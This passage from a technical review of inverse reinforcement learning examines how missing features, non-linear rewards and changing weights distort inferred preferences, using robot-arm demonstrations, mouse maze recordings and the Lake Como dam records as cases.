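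Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1, which in effect makes β the size of the fitted weights. When the dam analyst left out an independent request from the town, the fitted weight on electricity shrank from 1 to 0.20, which would count as low confidence. But when the analyst left out harm to fish, which always increased with electricity, the fitted weight was −1. This has the wrong sign, but its size is still 1, so it would not count as low confidence.

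Bobu and colleagues found both patterns when they asked 12 people to guide the robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants had to avoid the laptop, the robot assigned high confidence to the right weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance the model didn't include, the robot assigned low confidence to every set of weights.

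The warning failed for some movements when the participants were in a different position, even though the cup started and ended at the same points. Several participants who were avoiding their own bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was the reason for their route. When other participants moved the cup near the laptop, the robot's confidence was low. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, though the laptop remained the favoured explanation. Varied demonstrations can therefore reveal that a feature is missing when a single demonstration does not.

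Low confidence can also arise when no feature is missing. According to the robot's feature, the best way to keep the cup near the table is to lower it at once and then move it sideways, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration left the robot unsure what the person wanted, but all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

The same idea works when people push the robot to correct it. The robot compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. A much larger push suggests the person was trying to change something else, so the robot learns less from it. Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that treats every push as equally reliable, in a user study with 12 participants. The choice of method significantly affected how far the robot ended up from the intended behaviour, and the effect depended on whether the robot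 had the relevant feature.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive reward makes a missing feature harder to detect. Such a reward can fit more of what people do, so it takes more data to find behaviour that no set of weights fits. An analyst who replaces a linear reward with a network may therefore no longer see the poor fit that would have revealed the missing feature.

### Missing interactions in a simulated building

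A missing interaction between features may not matter for every use of the reward. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated building with eight zones, where one decision-maker, the follower, controls the heating and cooling, and another, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow. The leader wants to anticipate how the follower will respond but does not know the follower's reward, so it infers the reward from behaviour with a linear model whose features include the squared temperature deviation in each zone.

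Kusaka and colleagues then gave the leader the wrong features in several ways. They measured the leader's return, which is negative because it consists of costs, so values closer to zero are better.

| Features in the leader's model | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct | −129.59 |
| True reward includes products of two zones' deviations, model does not | −128.40 to −129.45 |
| Three largest zone weights fixed at their true values | −141.43 |
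| Three weights with the least informative data fixed at wrong values | −129.94 |
| Two redundant features added | −131.84 |
| Five redundant features added | −130.92 |
| Leader ignores how the follower will respond | −153.21 |

The missing products seem to have barely lowered the leader's return, although the first two rows involve followers with different rewards. But the return is weak evidence of whether the recovered weights were right. Fixing three weights at their true values, which limits what the method can adjust, lowered the return by about 12 points, while fixing three others at wrong values left it almost unchanged. Kusaka and colleagues also tested a leader who knew the follower's true reward, products included. It scored between −171.38 and −155.81, because the exact gradients were so large that they misdirected the search. Their method discards directions in which the data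 are weak, which keeps the gradients moderate. The results support using an imperfect linear reward to choose insulation in this building, but a regulator could not learn from them how the follower trades one zone's comfort against another's.

### Asking people about neglected features

Even a complete list of features can lead to wrong weights if the demonstrations say little about some of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a linear reward but give each feature its own level of attention, βᵢ:

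P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ).

If a person moves without regard to the laptop, either θᵢ is zero because they do not care about it, or βᵢ is zero because they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The data depend only on the product θᵢβᵢ, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases.

Merker, Walker and Bobu look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, because people who consistently attend to a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range. They simulate how much each feature varies when a demonstrator does and does not attend to it, and the robot uses these two distributions to work out which features the person probably neglected. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It gives the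 named features more weight in the new demonstrations and less in the old ones.

In simulation, this usually recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The result was less clear in a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the true reward, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021. Asking for demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and first showing people what the robot had learned made it worse by 0.016. However, only the condition that named the feature used the special weighting. Without the weighting, that condition made the reward worse by 0.017, and when all three conditions used it, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature seems to have helped mainly by telling the robot which feature each new demonstration was about. The researchers also supplied the correct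 neglected feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect it from people's demonstrations.

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature once may struggle again, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same three researchers, has the robot show people two movements and ask which they prefer. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-demonstrated features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements it should learn the most from. Compared with a standard method that keeps all the original estimates, this improved the simulated reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with another 12 people, discarding the bad estimates and naming the neglected feature each significantly improved the recovered reward, and combining them worked better than either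 alone. The researchers again told the robot which feature was neglected.

In the simulations, telling people to focus on one neglected feature made their answers depend only on that feature, so the answers carried no information about how to balance it against the others. When only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. For the dam, asking the operator to compare two plans that differ only in shortage would not show how much flooding the operator would accept to avoid a shortage. The analyst would need to ask about plans that differ in both.

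Both methods start from a list of candidate features and a reward that is linear in them. They can correct a weight that the demonstrations left uncertain, but they cannot infer that the operator cares about bathers if the list has no feature for bathers.

### Choosing how complex the reward should be

An analyst with several possible sets of features can let the data help to choose between them. A richer set is more likely to contain the true reward but needs more data to fit. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, balance the two by minimising

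error on the demonstrations + 2 × penalty for complexity.

Qu and colleagues measure the error of a candidate reward without solving the planning problem. If a policy is the best one under some reward, no small change to the policy can increase its expected score, so the gradient of the score is zero. For each candidate reward, they estimate this gradient from the demonstrations and count a larger gradient as a larger error. They require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, because setting every weight to zero would otherwise give a perfect fit.

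The penalty comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. For a linear reward, this complexity is at most

(B/√M) · Σ Φₚ,

where B limits the size of the weights, M is the number of demonstrations and Φₚ is the largest size of feature p in the data. Going from ten features to twenty of the same size doubles the bound, and the analyst needs four times as many demonstrations to bring it back down. Qu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen reward does nearly as well as the best available compromise between error and complexity.

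The guarantee covers only the feature sets the analyst proposes, and it assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the analyst knows the form of the policy. The penalty also depends on units, so measuring a feature in litres instead of cubic metres makes it look a thousand times more complex. Features that the operator cannot influence can also mislead the analyst. For example, a reward for rainfall makes every policy optimal, so its true gradient is zero and the reward appears to explain any behaviour.

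Held-out likelihood, the probability a fitted model assigns to behaviour not used in the fitting, is a simpler criterion. It penalises overfitting without a formula for complexity. But the choice of held-out data matters. In the highway experiment, the linear reward looked nearly as good as the Gaussian process until the road changed. Similarly, if an analyst wants to predict releases after a new reservoir opens upstream, held-out years from before it opened may not show which reward is better.

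### Reading a non-linear reward

A linear reward has a single rate of exchange between flooding and shortage, but with a non-linear reward the rate depends on the state. Suppose the reward is −2x − d²/20, where x is flooding and d is shortage. One more unit of flooding lowers the reward by 2, and a small increase in shortage lowers it by about d/10 per unit. The operator would therefore accept about 20/d more units of shortage to avoid one unit of flooding, which is 4 units when the shortage is 5 but only 1 when it is 20.

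An analyst can calculate the same slopes for a Gaussian process or a neural network, but no single parameter contains them. The relevances in a Gaussian process show which features affect the reward, but not whether the operator likes or dislikes them, and a network's weights show neither. A single conjunction is easier to read, but a long list of overlapping ones can be just as hard to interpret. A regulator who wants an exchange rate from any of these models has to specify the lake level, the shortage and everything else the reward depends on.

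## Rewards whose weights change over time

Even with a non-linear reward, the operator's trade-off between flooding and shortage is the same in 1970 and 2010 if the lake is in the same state. An analyst who suspects that the operator's priorities changed needs weights that can change too. Separate weights for every day could fit any records, so each method has to limit how the weights change. Some methods let them drift slowly, while others let them jump between a few fixed sets. The method used on the Lake Como records divides the records into a few long regimes, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the rewards that need the fewest switches.

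Researchers have tested several of these methods on the mice in the 127-location maze.

### Gradual drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model a mouse's reward as a mixture of a few maps. Each map uₖ gives every location in the maze a number, and the reward at step t is

rₜ(s) = α₁ₜu₁(s) + … + α_Kₜu_K(s).

One map might place reward at the water port and another at the entrance. The maps stay fixed, and each weight follows a Gaussian random walk, changing at every step by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The reward is linear with changing weights, but the method also learns the features, which are the maps. For 127 locations and runs of 20 steps, two maps and their weights need 294 parameters, compared with 2,540 for a separate reward at every location and step.

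The random walk penalizes sudden changes in the weights. A change of size ε in one step lowers the log-likelihood by ε²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1, a jump of 1 in a single step lowers it by 50, while the same change spread evenly over ten steps lowers it by only 5.

Ashwood and colleagues fit the model by alternating between the two sets of unknowns. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the observed choices more probable, with a penalty on large values. Then they hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights, with the penalty on sudden changes. For each step t, the method solves a full decision problem as if the weights at t would never change. A run of 20 steps therefore needs 20 solutions each time they adjust the weights, and a century of daily dam records with separate weights for each day would need about 36,500.

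The weights change from step to step in the same way in every run, so Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar runs, 200 from the mice that were short of water and 207 from the others. They say the method needs more than a hundred runs. If each year at the dam counted as a run, the method could represent seasonal changes in the weights, but not changes over decades.

For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds the entrance was worth more than the port. For the mice with enough water, which had no port, one map again rewarded the entrance. The other, which Ashwood and colleagues called "explore", rewarded many places in the maze but not the entrance. For both groups, the model predicted held-out runs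 much better than a linear reward or a neural-network reward that stayed constant.

The records do not fully determine the maps. If we replace the two maps with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and transform the weights in the same way, every reward stays the same. Both penalties also stay the same if σ is the same for both maps, as it was here. The records therefore support the changing reward at the port better than they support the division into a water map and a home map.

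### Abrupt switches without memory

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the method introduced in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assumes that a mouse has K possible aims, each with its own reward, and pursues one at a time. The aims follow a Markov chain:

P(next aim is j | current aim is i) = Λᵢⱼ.

If the probability of keeping an aim is 95% at each step, the aim lasts 20 steps on average. This probability is constant, so under this model a mouse that has just drunk is no more likely to change its aim than one still looking for water.

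The mouse's aims are hidden, so the method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. The first estimates how probable each aim is at each step, using everything the mouse did before and after that step. The second updates the switching probabilities and fits each aim's reward to the steps at which the mouse was probably pursuing that aim.

Solving linear equations gives the rewards. Suppose that, when pursuing one aim, the mouse turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20%. Under the Boltzmann model with σ = 1, the Q value of turning left must be log 4, or about 1.39, higher than that of turning right. If the discounted value of what comes next is 1 higher on the left, the immediate reward for turning left must be 0.39 higher. Solving such equations for all locations is much faster than repeatedly adjusting a trial reward. But the reward has a separate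 value for every location and action, so it can reproduce any set of choice probabilities.

### Switches that depend on place and recent history

A thirsty mouse should be likelier to change its aim at the water port than halfway there. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, therefore let the switching probabilities depend on the mouse's location as well as its current aim. Their method, SWIRL, also lets each reward depend on recent locations. With one past location, the model is

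P(next aim | current aim, sₜ) and r(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) for each aim.

The reward for arriving at the port can then differ from the reward for staying there, which makes sense because the port gives no water for a while after each drink.

SWIRL also uses expectation-maximisation, but it adjusts the rewards gradually instead of solving for them directly. Each adjustment traces the reward's effect through 100 rounds of value calculations. The number of states grows quickly with the length of the history, and Ke and colleagues mainly used a single past location.

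### Switches learned by a neural network

PRISM, the method of Sheng and colleagues, does not need a fixed length of history. A small recurrent neural network processes a run one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what has happened. At each step, it gives a probability fₖ for each aim k. The reward for each aim stays the same over time, and only the aim changes.

Suppose a mouse at a junction turns towards the water port, and the model includes three possible aims for the mouse: water, home and exploration. One round of expectation-maximisation works as follows.

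First, the method combines the network's output with how well each aim explains the turn:

P(aim k | data) = fₖπₖ(a|s) / Σⱼ fⱼπⱼ(a|s).

Say the network gives probabilities of 0.5 to water, 0.3 to home and 0.2 to exploration, and the current policies for those aims give this turn probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. The products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.82 for water, 0.06 for home and 0.12 for exploration.

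Next, the method trains the network to give probabilities closer to 0.82, 0.06 and 0.12 at this point in the run. In the maze, Sheng and colleagues added two penalties that discourage sharp changes in the probabilities between steps.

Finally, the method updates the three rewards. The turn counts as 0.82 of an observation for the water reward, 0.06 for the home reward and 0.12 for the exploration reward. The method uses these fractional counts to solve for each reward, with the same kind of linear equations as in hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The next round starts from the new network and rewards.

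Given the network's output, the method can estimate the aim at each step separately, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of aims instead of its square. This saves little time in the maze, where estimating the aims takes 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second round and fitting the rewards takes about 1.8. The recurrent network also uses only the past, whereas a Markov-chain model can use a mouse's later arrival at the port as evidence that it was already looking for water.

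### Tracking a reward as data arrive

These methods need the whole record before they start. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021) instead update an estimate as each observation arrives. They study decision-makers that are still learning and repeatedly adjust the settings θ of their policy in the direction that seems to increase their expected reward R(θ). The observer infers that direction from successive settings. An operator who keeps adjusting a target lake level would provide this kind of data, but daily releases alone would not.

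The observer keeps a point x in the space of settings and moves it at every observation. Apart from a correction for where the learners start, the rule is

new x = x + μ × closeness of θ to x × observed gradient + random noise.

The closeness term gives little weight to gradients measured far from x. In the long run, the fraction of time x spends near a setting is proportional to exp(βR), so the logarithm of that fraction gives the reward there, up to an unknown scale and constant.

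The step size μ stays constant, so older data count for less and less in the estimate. In a simpler case, suppose the observer sees noisy measurements of one weight and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each one. If the weight jumps, the estimate covers 65% of the gap on average after 10 observations and 95% after 29. An ordinary average over 1,000 earlier observations would need another 1,000 to cover half the gap. But even if the weight stays constant, the estimate never stops fluctuating, and its standard deviation is about 23% of a single measurement's.

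Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse rewards that jump more slowly than the estimate adapts, at about the same rate, or faster. Their results apply in the limit as the step size becomes very small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) lists an analysis for finite amounts of data as future work.

The analyst has to choose some settings for every method before fitting:

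| Method | Settings to choose | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Number of maps, σ, penalty on the maps, discount factor | 20 minutes on a laptop for about 4,000 decisions |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Number of aims, discount factor | Estimating the aims takes time proportional to the square of their number |
| SWIRL | Number of aims, length of history, noise level, discount factor | 15–30 minutes on a data-centre GPU with one past location, 2–3 hours with three |
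| PRISM | Number of aims, size of the network, smoothness penalties, discount factor | About 5 minutes on a laptop GPU for the maze |
| Krishnamurthy and Yin's tracker | Step size, width of the closeness function | One small update per observation |

### Do the weights drift or jump?

The paper on hierarchical inverse Q-learning compared that method with dynamic IRL and concluded that a step function describes changes in animals' aims better than a smooth curve does. On the same 200 runs by thirsty mice, hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted held-out choices better and scored better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. That criterion favoured two aims, which the researchers called "thirsty" and "tired".

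The two methods differed in more than how their rewards changed over time. Dynamic IRL used rewards that depend only on location, while hierarchical inverse Q-learning had a separate reward for every location and action. In a simulated grid world, hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted better even when both methods had a single constant reward, so at least part of its advantage there did not come from how it modelled change. The simulated agent was also designed to switch abruptly, usually after hitting a barrier. In the maze, the researchers fitted hierarchical inverse Q-learning from ten starting points and kept the fit that did best on the test data, which probably makes its score a little too high.

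The shared timetable in dynamic IRL can also make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose each mouse looks for water and then abruptly switches to heading straight home, with the switches spread evenly between the 5th and 15th second. At the 10th second, half the mice are still looking for water. A single weight fitted to all of them will fall gradually, even though each mouse switched abruptly. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning assumes abrupt switches, but its estimated probability of the "thirsty" aim also fell gradually when the researchers averaged it over the 200 runs.

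*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* argues instead that animals combine several components of behaviour at once, in proportions that change smoothly. Its maze experiment can't settle the question, because the researchers first used an earlier algorithm to divide the runs into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, then treated the rewards inferred for these three modes as the true ones. Those rewards correlated at only about 0.4 with an idealised version in which the water reward is all at the port, the home reward is all at the entrance, and the exploration reward is the same everywhere.

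### The mouse labyrinth

SWIRL and PRISM do not require the runs to be similar, so Ke and colleagues could use much more of the recordings. They cut the sequences of locations from the ten thirsty mice's seven hours in the maze into 238 stretches of 500 steps, fitted SWIRL to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The predictions improved when the switching probabilities could depend on location, and also when the rewards could depend on the previous location.

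Ke and colleagues tried two to five aims and chose three, which they named water, home and explore. The water reward was highest at the water port, the home reward was highest at the entrance, and the explore reward was high in most of the rest of the maze. Under the explore reward, a mouse at the port gained more by leaving (1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1) than by staying (0.4), as expected when the port has just run dry. Adding a fourth aim mainly split exploration into two similar parts.

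Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 stretches and five-fold cross-validation, in which they fitted each model to four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. PRISM also found water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 with three aims, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with three aims and one past location. If these figures are averages of natural logarithms per decision, as their size suggests, they correspond to the following typical probabilities for the mouse's actual choice:

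| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One constant reward | −0.871 | 42% |
| PRISM, two aims | −0.760 | 47% |
| SWIRL, three aims | −0.73 | 48% |
| PRISM, three aims | −0.646 | 52% |
| PRISM, four aims | −0.587 | 56% |
| PRISM, six aims | −0.521 | 59% |

Choosing randomly among the four actions would score −1.386, or 25%. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which also assumes a constant reward, did worse than PRISM too.

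The gap between one reward and three is large, but the ranking of PRISM above SWIRL is less certain. Ke and colleagues found that SWIRL predicted even better with two or three past locations, but Sheng and colleagues did not include those versions. PRISM's result also depends on the type of network. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, scored −0.627, while a transformer scored −0.871, no better than a single constant reward.

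More seriously, PRISM's network in the maze receives the mouse's current action as well as its location. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one policy that turns left 90% of the time and another that turns right 90% of the time. A network that receives the action can select the left-turning policy whenever the mouse turns left and the other whenever it turns right. Every turn then gets a probability of 0.9, so the probabilities of left and right add up to 1.8 instead of 1. Each turn scores −0.105, although a prediction made without seeing the turn can't average better than −0.693.

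Sheng and colleagues do not describe a different input for the held-out data. If the network received the current action for those data too, PRISM's scores are not true predictive probabilities or comparable with SWIRL's, which Ke and colleagues calculate from the probability of a whole sequence. The smoothness penalties would limit the advantage this gives PRISM but not remove it. A fair comparison would give the network only the current location and what happened earlier.

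Neither team describes testing its models on mice left out of the fitting. If data from the same mouse appeared in both the fitting and the test sets, the scores measure how well the models predict other parts of that mouse's night, and are weaker evidence of how well they would predict a new mouse's behaviour.

### The frustration grid world

Sheng and colleagues also tested PRISM on their simulated agent, which gets more frustrated as it hits barriers and so becomes more likely to abandon its goal. When it gives up, it heads back to the start and its frustration counter resets. A Markov chain with only two aims cannot represent how the frustration builds up, but PRISM's network can in principle learn to count the collisions.

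With 1,024 simulated runs, PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, though hierarchical inverse Q-learning was close behind. Sheng and colleagues also measured how far the value of the recovered policy was from the value of the true policy, judged by the true reward. Lower errors are better:

| Method | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 |
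| One reward, fitted with linear equations | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| One reward, maximum causal entropy | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| One reward, maximum entropy | 6.61 | 6.76 |

In Sheng and colleagues' figures, a single reward fitted with linear equations had a lower error than PRISM for the "goal" aim, although they write that PRISM had the lowest error for both aims. The simulation was designed to require memory, but PRISM's error was only 0.11 lower than the memoryless model's for one aim and 0.52 lower for the other. For the larger difference, each method's standard deviation was about 0.4.

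### What better prediction proves

Ke and colleagues' simulation shows that a model can predict behaviour better without recovering the true rewards. Their agent moved around a small grid, switching between looking for water and going home, and could drink only once per visit. All four versions of SWIRL predicted held-out behaviour better than a model with a single reward, but only the version that used both location-dependent switching and the agent's previous location recovered the two rewards accurately.

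The rewards in PRISM and hierarchical inverse Q-learning can reproduce any choice probabilities. An analyst could therefore replace each reward with a table of how often the mouse turns each way at each junction and fit the data equally well, so the likelihood cannot show that the mice have goals. The maze results support the idea that mice switch between different patterns of movement. An analyst could show that those patterns come from rewards only if the rewards predicted something that the tables cannot.

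Memory could also explain part of the improvement. If mice walk along a corridor equally often in each direction and continue the same way 90% of the time, a policy based only on the current location gives each direction a 50% chance and scores −0.69. A model with persistent "outward" and "inward" goals can score close to −0.33, but so can a single policy that also uses the previous location. Neither maze study with 500-step stretches compared its models with one constant reward that depends on past locations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires changing goals.

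The paper on hierarchical inverse Q-learning does include this kind of comparison for another task. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the water switched sides once a mouse was choosing well. Even with the last three choices and their outcomes included in the state, a model with several aims predicted much better than one with a single aim. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time when pursuing the "exploitation" aim, compared with 64% and 56% for the other two. The "exploitation" aim also became less probable just after the water switched sides. The experimenters controlled these switches and gave the model no direct information about them.

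Held-out likelihood is a poor guide to the number of goals. In the maze, PRISM's score was still improving at six goals, though more slowly. On recordings of people remotely controlling a robot arm, the score rose from −2.52 with one goal to −0.82 with six. Sheng and colleagues presented the results for four goals, named approach, grasp, carry and idle, because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. Choosing four is a reasonable way to make a summary readable, but it does not show that the person controlling the robot had four separate rewards.

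Both teams offer evidence beyond prediction. Visits to the water port usually came near the end of SWIRL's water-seeking segments, although Ke and colleagues had not given the model the port's location. In a separate experiment with mice moving freely in an empty arena, they compared the inferred rewards with dopamine levels in the animals' brains, which they had not used to fit the model. The correlations for the five inferred modes ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. All four versions of SWIRL also predicted these mice's behaviour better than two models without rewards did. The maze study does not include this comparison.

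Moving the water port would be a stronger test. Once a thirsty mouse had found the new port, the analyst could move the inferred water reward there, change nothing else, and predict the mouse's route from any part of the maze. A table of the mouse's old turning habits would wrongly predict a route to the old port. None of these studies tested its inferred rewards in this way.

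## Curved preferences or changing ones? The Lake Como dam

Suppose a dam operator gives up more flood protection to save water after 2003 than before. The operator's priorities may have changed, which would violate the assumption of constant weights. Or the operator may always have valued water more when it was scarce, and 2003 was a dry year. The reward would then be constant but not linear. Both explanations can lead to the same water releases, so an analyst who relaxes only one assumption will tend to conclude that it was the one violated.

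### How a curve can look like a change

Let x be the water available to farms, with 1 for a normal year, and suppose its value is always ln(x). Each extra unit is then worth less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. While x stays close to some typical value x₀,

ln(x) ≈ ln(x₀) + (x − x₀)/x₀.

On the right, only x/x₀ depends on what the operator does. An analyst who fits a linear reward to a short period therefore recovers a weight of 1/x₀, the slope of the curve under that period's conditions. The weight is 0.5 in a wet decade when x is about 2, and 2 in a dry decade when x is about 0.5. The operator seems to care four times as much about water in the dry decade, although they valued it at ln(x) in both.

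Many methods rescale the weights to add up to 1, and this spreads the apparent change to other features. Suppose each unit of flood protection is always worth 1 to this operator. In the wet decade the slopes are 0.5 for water and 1 for flood protection, or 0.33 and 0.67 after rescaling. In the dry decade they are 2 and 1, or 0.67 and 0.33. The rescaled weight on flood protection has halved, but the operator's attitude to floods hasn't changed.

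An analyst can also mistake a changing weight for a curved reward. Suppose the value of water is linear, with a weight of 0.5 in the wet decade and 2 in the dry one, because the farms have switched to a more valuable crop. If the analyst allows a curved reward but no change over time, they will find a curve such as ln(x), which has a slope of 0.5 at x = 2 and 2 at x = 0.5. If every wet day falls in one decade and every dry day in the other, no amount of data on releases can separate the two explanations.

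Economists met a similar equivalence in forecasting. Granger (2008), in *Non-Linear Models*, showed that a linear model with changing coefficients can approximate any non-linear model. He called the result White's Theorem because Hal White, who also wrote the 1982 paper on misspecified models, proved it for him. Teräsvirta (2017), in *Sir Clive Granger's contributions to nonlinear time series and econometrics*, gives the short proof. If a series y has a finite mean and is never exactly zero, then

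E[yₜ | past] = pₜyₜ₋₁, where pₜ = E[yₜ | past]/yₜ₋₁.

However curved the true relationship is, the changing coefficient pₜ absorbs the curve.

The same algebra works for a reward, since ln(x) equals x times a weight of ln(x)/x. But at x = 0.5 this weight is −1.39, as if the operator disliked water. Choices depend on how much the reward differs between options, so a model fitted to behaviour would instead estimate the weight as the slope of ln(x), which is 2 at that point. The theorem guarantees that some changing weights can reproduce a curve, but these may not be the weights an analyst finds.

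### One scoring rule and changing weights

*Balancing operator's risk averseness in model predictive control* (Koo, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this effect in a simulation of the Daecheong reservoir in South Korea. A non-linear rule called the evaluator scores each release plan on eight aims, including a low peak release, few changes to the planned schedule, and little opening and closing of the spillway gates. Optimising these directly would take too long during a flood, so the controller minimises a weighted sum of five linear objectives over the next 6 to 24 hours. Every hour, a search algorithm looks for the weights that produce the plan with the best evaluator score.

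The best weights changed from hour to hour. In a simulation of the July 2016 flood with an 18-hour horizon, a low weight on keeping the lake within its target range worked best while the inflow was rising, and a high weight became best at hour 90. Koo and colleagues conclude that operators' preferences are dynamic. But the evaluator was the same every hour, so if it represents the operator's preferences, those preferences were constant and curved. The weights also had to make up for aims that the linear objectives left out, such as sparing the gates. The simulation involved no choices by real operators, although Koo drew on personal experience of reservoir operation to define the aims.

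Changing the weights was still useful. With a six-hour horizon, it kept the peak release to 2,367 cubic metres per second, compared with 3,710 and 3,617 for two sets of fixed weights. The lake peaked 57 to 78 centimetres higher, but the total penalty under the evaluator was lower. An engineer can therefore use changing linear weights to approximate a constant curved preference without deciding whether anyone's priorities have changed.

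### The Lake Como records

Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the decisions of the Lake Como dam's operator, using daily lake levels, inflows and releases from 1946, when the dam began operating, to 2010. The released water flows down the River Adda to eight hydroelectric plants and 1,400 square kilometres of irrigated land. Snowmelt fills the lake from May to July. The city of Como, at the lowest point of the shore, is the most exposed to floods.

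Likmeta and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three features. If r is the day's release and d is the demand for water downstream, the features appear to be:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Demand | −max(d − r, 0) |
| Flood | −((120 − r)/115)² for r from 5 to 120, 0 above 120, −1 below 5 |
| Drought | −((r − 5)/495)² for r from 5 to 500, 0 below 5, −1 above 500 |

The published formulas for demand and flood seem to contain misprints, which the table corrects. The published flood penalty is zero for every release above 5, which contradicts the formula's middle case. The published demand feature is max(r − d, 0), which measures surplus water, although the article describes it as a deficit. An earlier reservoir model, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014), uses the version in the table. If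 the analysis used the published demand formula, a positive weight on demand would mean the operator liked to release more water than the users needed.

The flood and drought features are already curved functions of the amount of water released. One more unit of release reduces the flood penalty ten times as much at a release of 20 as at 110. Neither formula includes the lake level, although Likmeta and colleagues describe the flood penalty as applying to small releases when the lake is high and the drought penalty to large releases when it is low. As published, the formulas penalise a small release just as much when the lake is almost empty as when it is about to flood Como.

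### From daily releases to regimes

The method first fits a policy to the records. It models each day's release as a linear function of the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the current demand and the last two releases, plus random variation. It then estimates how a small change in each of the policy's parameters θ would affect the expected total of each feature, μᵢ. Like Qu and colleagues' method for choosing features, it uses the fact that the gradient of the score is zero at the best policy:

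Σ wᵢ∇μᵢ(θ) = 0.

Suppose there are only two features, and releasing slightly more water in spring would improve the yearly flood total by 2 and worsen the drought total by 3. If the operator has no reason to change the policy, 2 times the flood weight must equal 3 times the drought weight. If the weights add up to 1, the flood weight is 0.6 and the drought weight is 0.4.

With real data, usually no weights satisfy the equation exactly for every parameter. Likmeta and colleagues therefore look for the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that come closest, and they give less influence to imprecise estimates. They can work from the historical records alone, without modelling the inflow or solving the planning problem.

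This method gives local slopes too. Suppose the operator maximises a smooth, curved function U of the yearly totals instead of a weighted sum. By the chain rule, no small change to the policy improves U when

Σ (∂U/∂μᵢ)∇μᵢ(θ) = 0.

This is the same equation, with the slopes of U in place of the weights. If the data determine the weights, the weights are the slopes of U at that period's totals, rescaled to add up to 1. A run of droughts that moves the totals to a steeper part of U will change the weights even if U stays the same.

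To find regimes, Likmeta and colleagues treat each year as a separate run and assume that a regime consists of consecutive years with the same weights. They fit weights to each of the 2,145 possible stretches in the 65-year record, then use dynamic programming to find the most probable division into a given number of regimes. For five regimes, this avoids checking each of the 635,376 possible divisions.

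Adding more regimes generally improves the fit. Likmeta and colleagues found a large improvement from one regime to two, and smaller ones after that. They judged four or five suitable and chose five as the easiest to interpret.

### One set of weights or five

| Period | Flood | Demand | Drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2010, as one regime | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
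| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 for demand and drought together | |
| 2003–2010 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Some of these figures follow from the rule that the weights add up to 1. The other two regimes cover 1946–1949 and 1950–1959, when Likmeta and colleagues think the operator was still learning to run the dam and leaned towards flood control.

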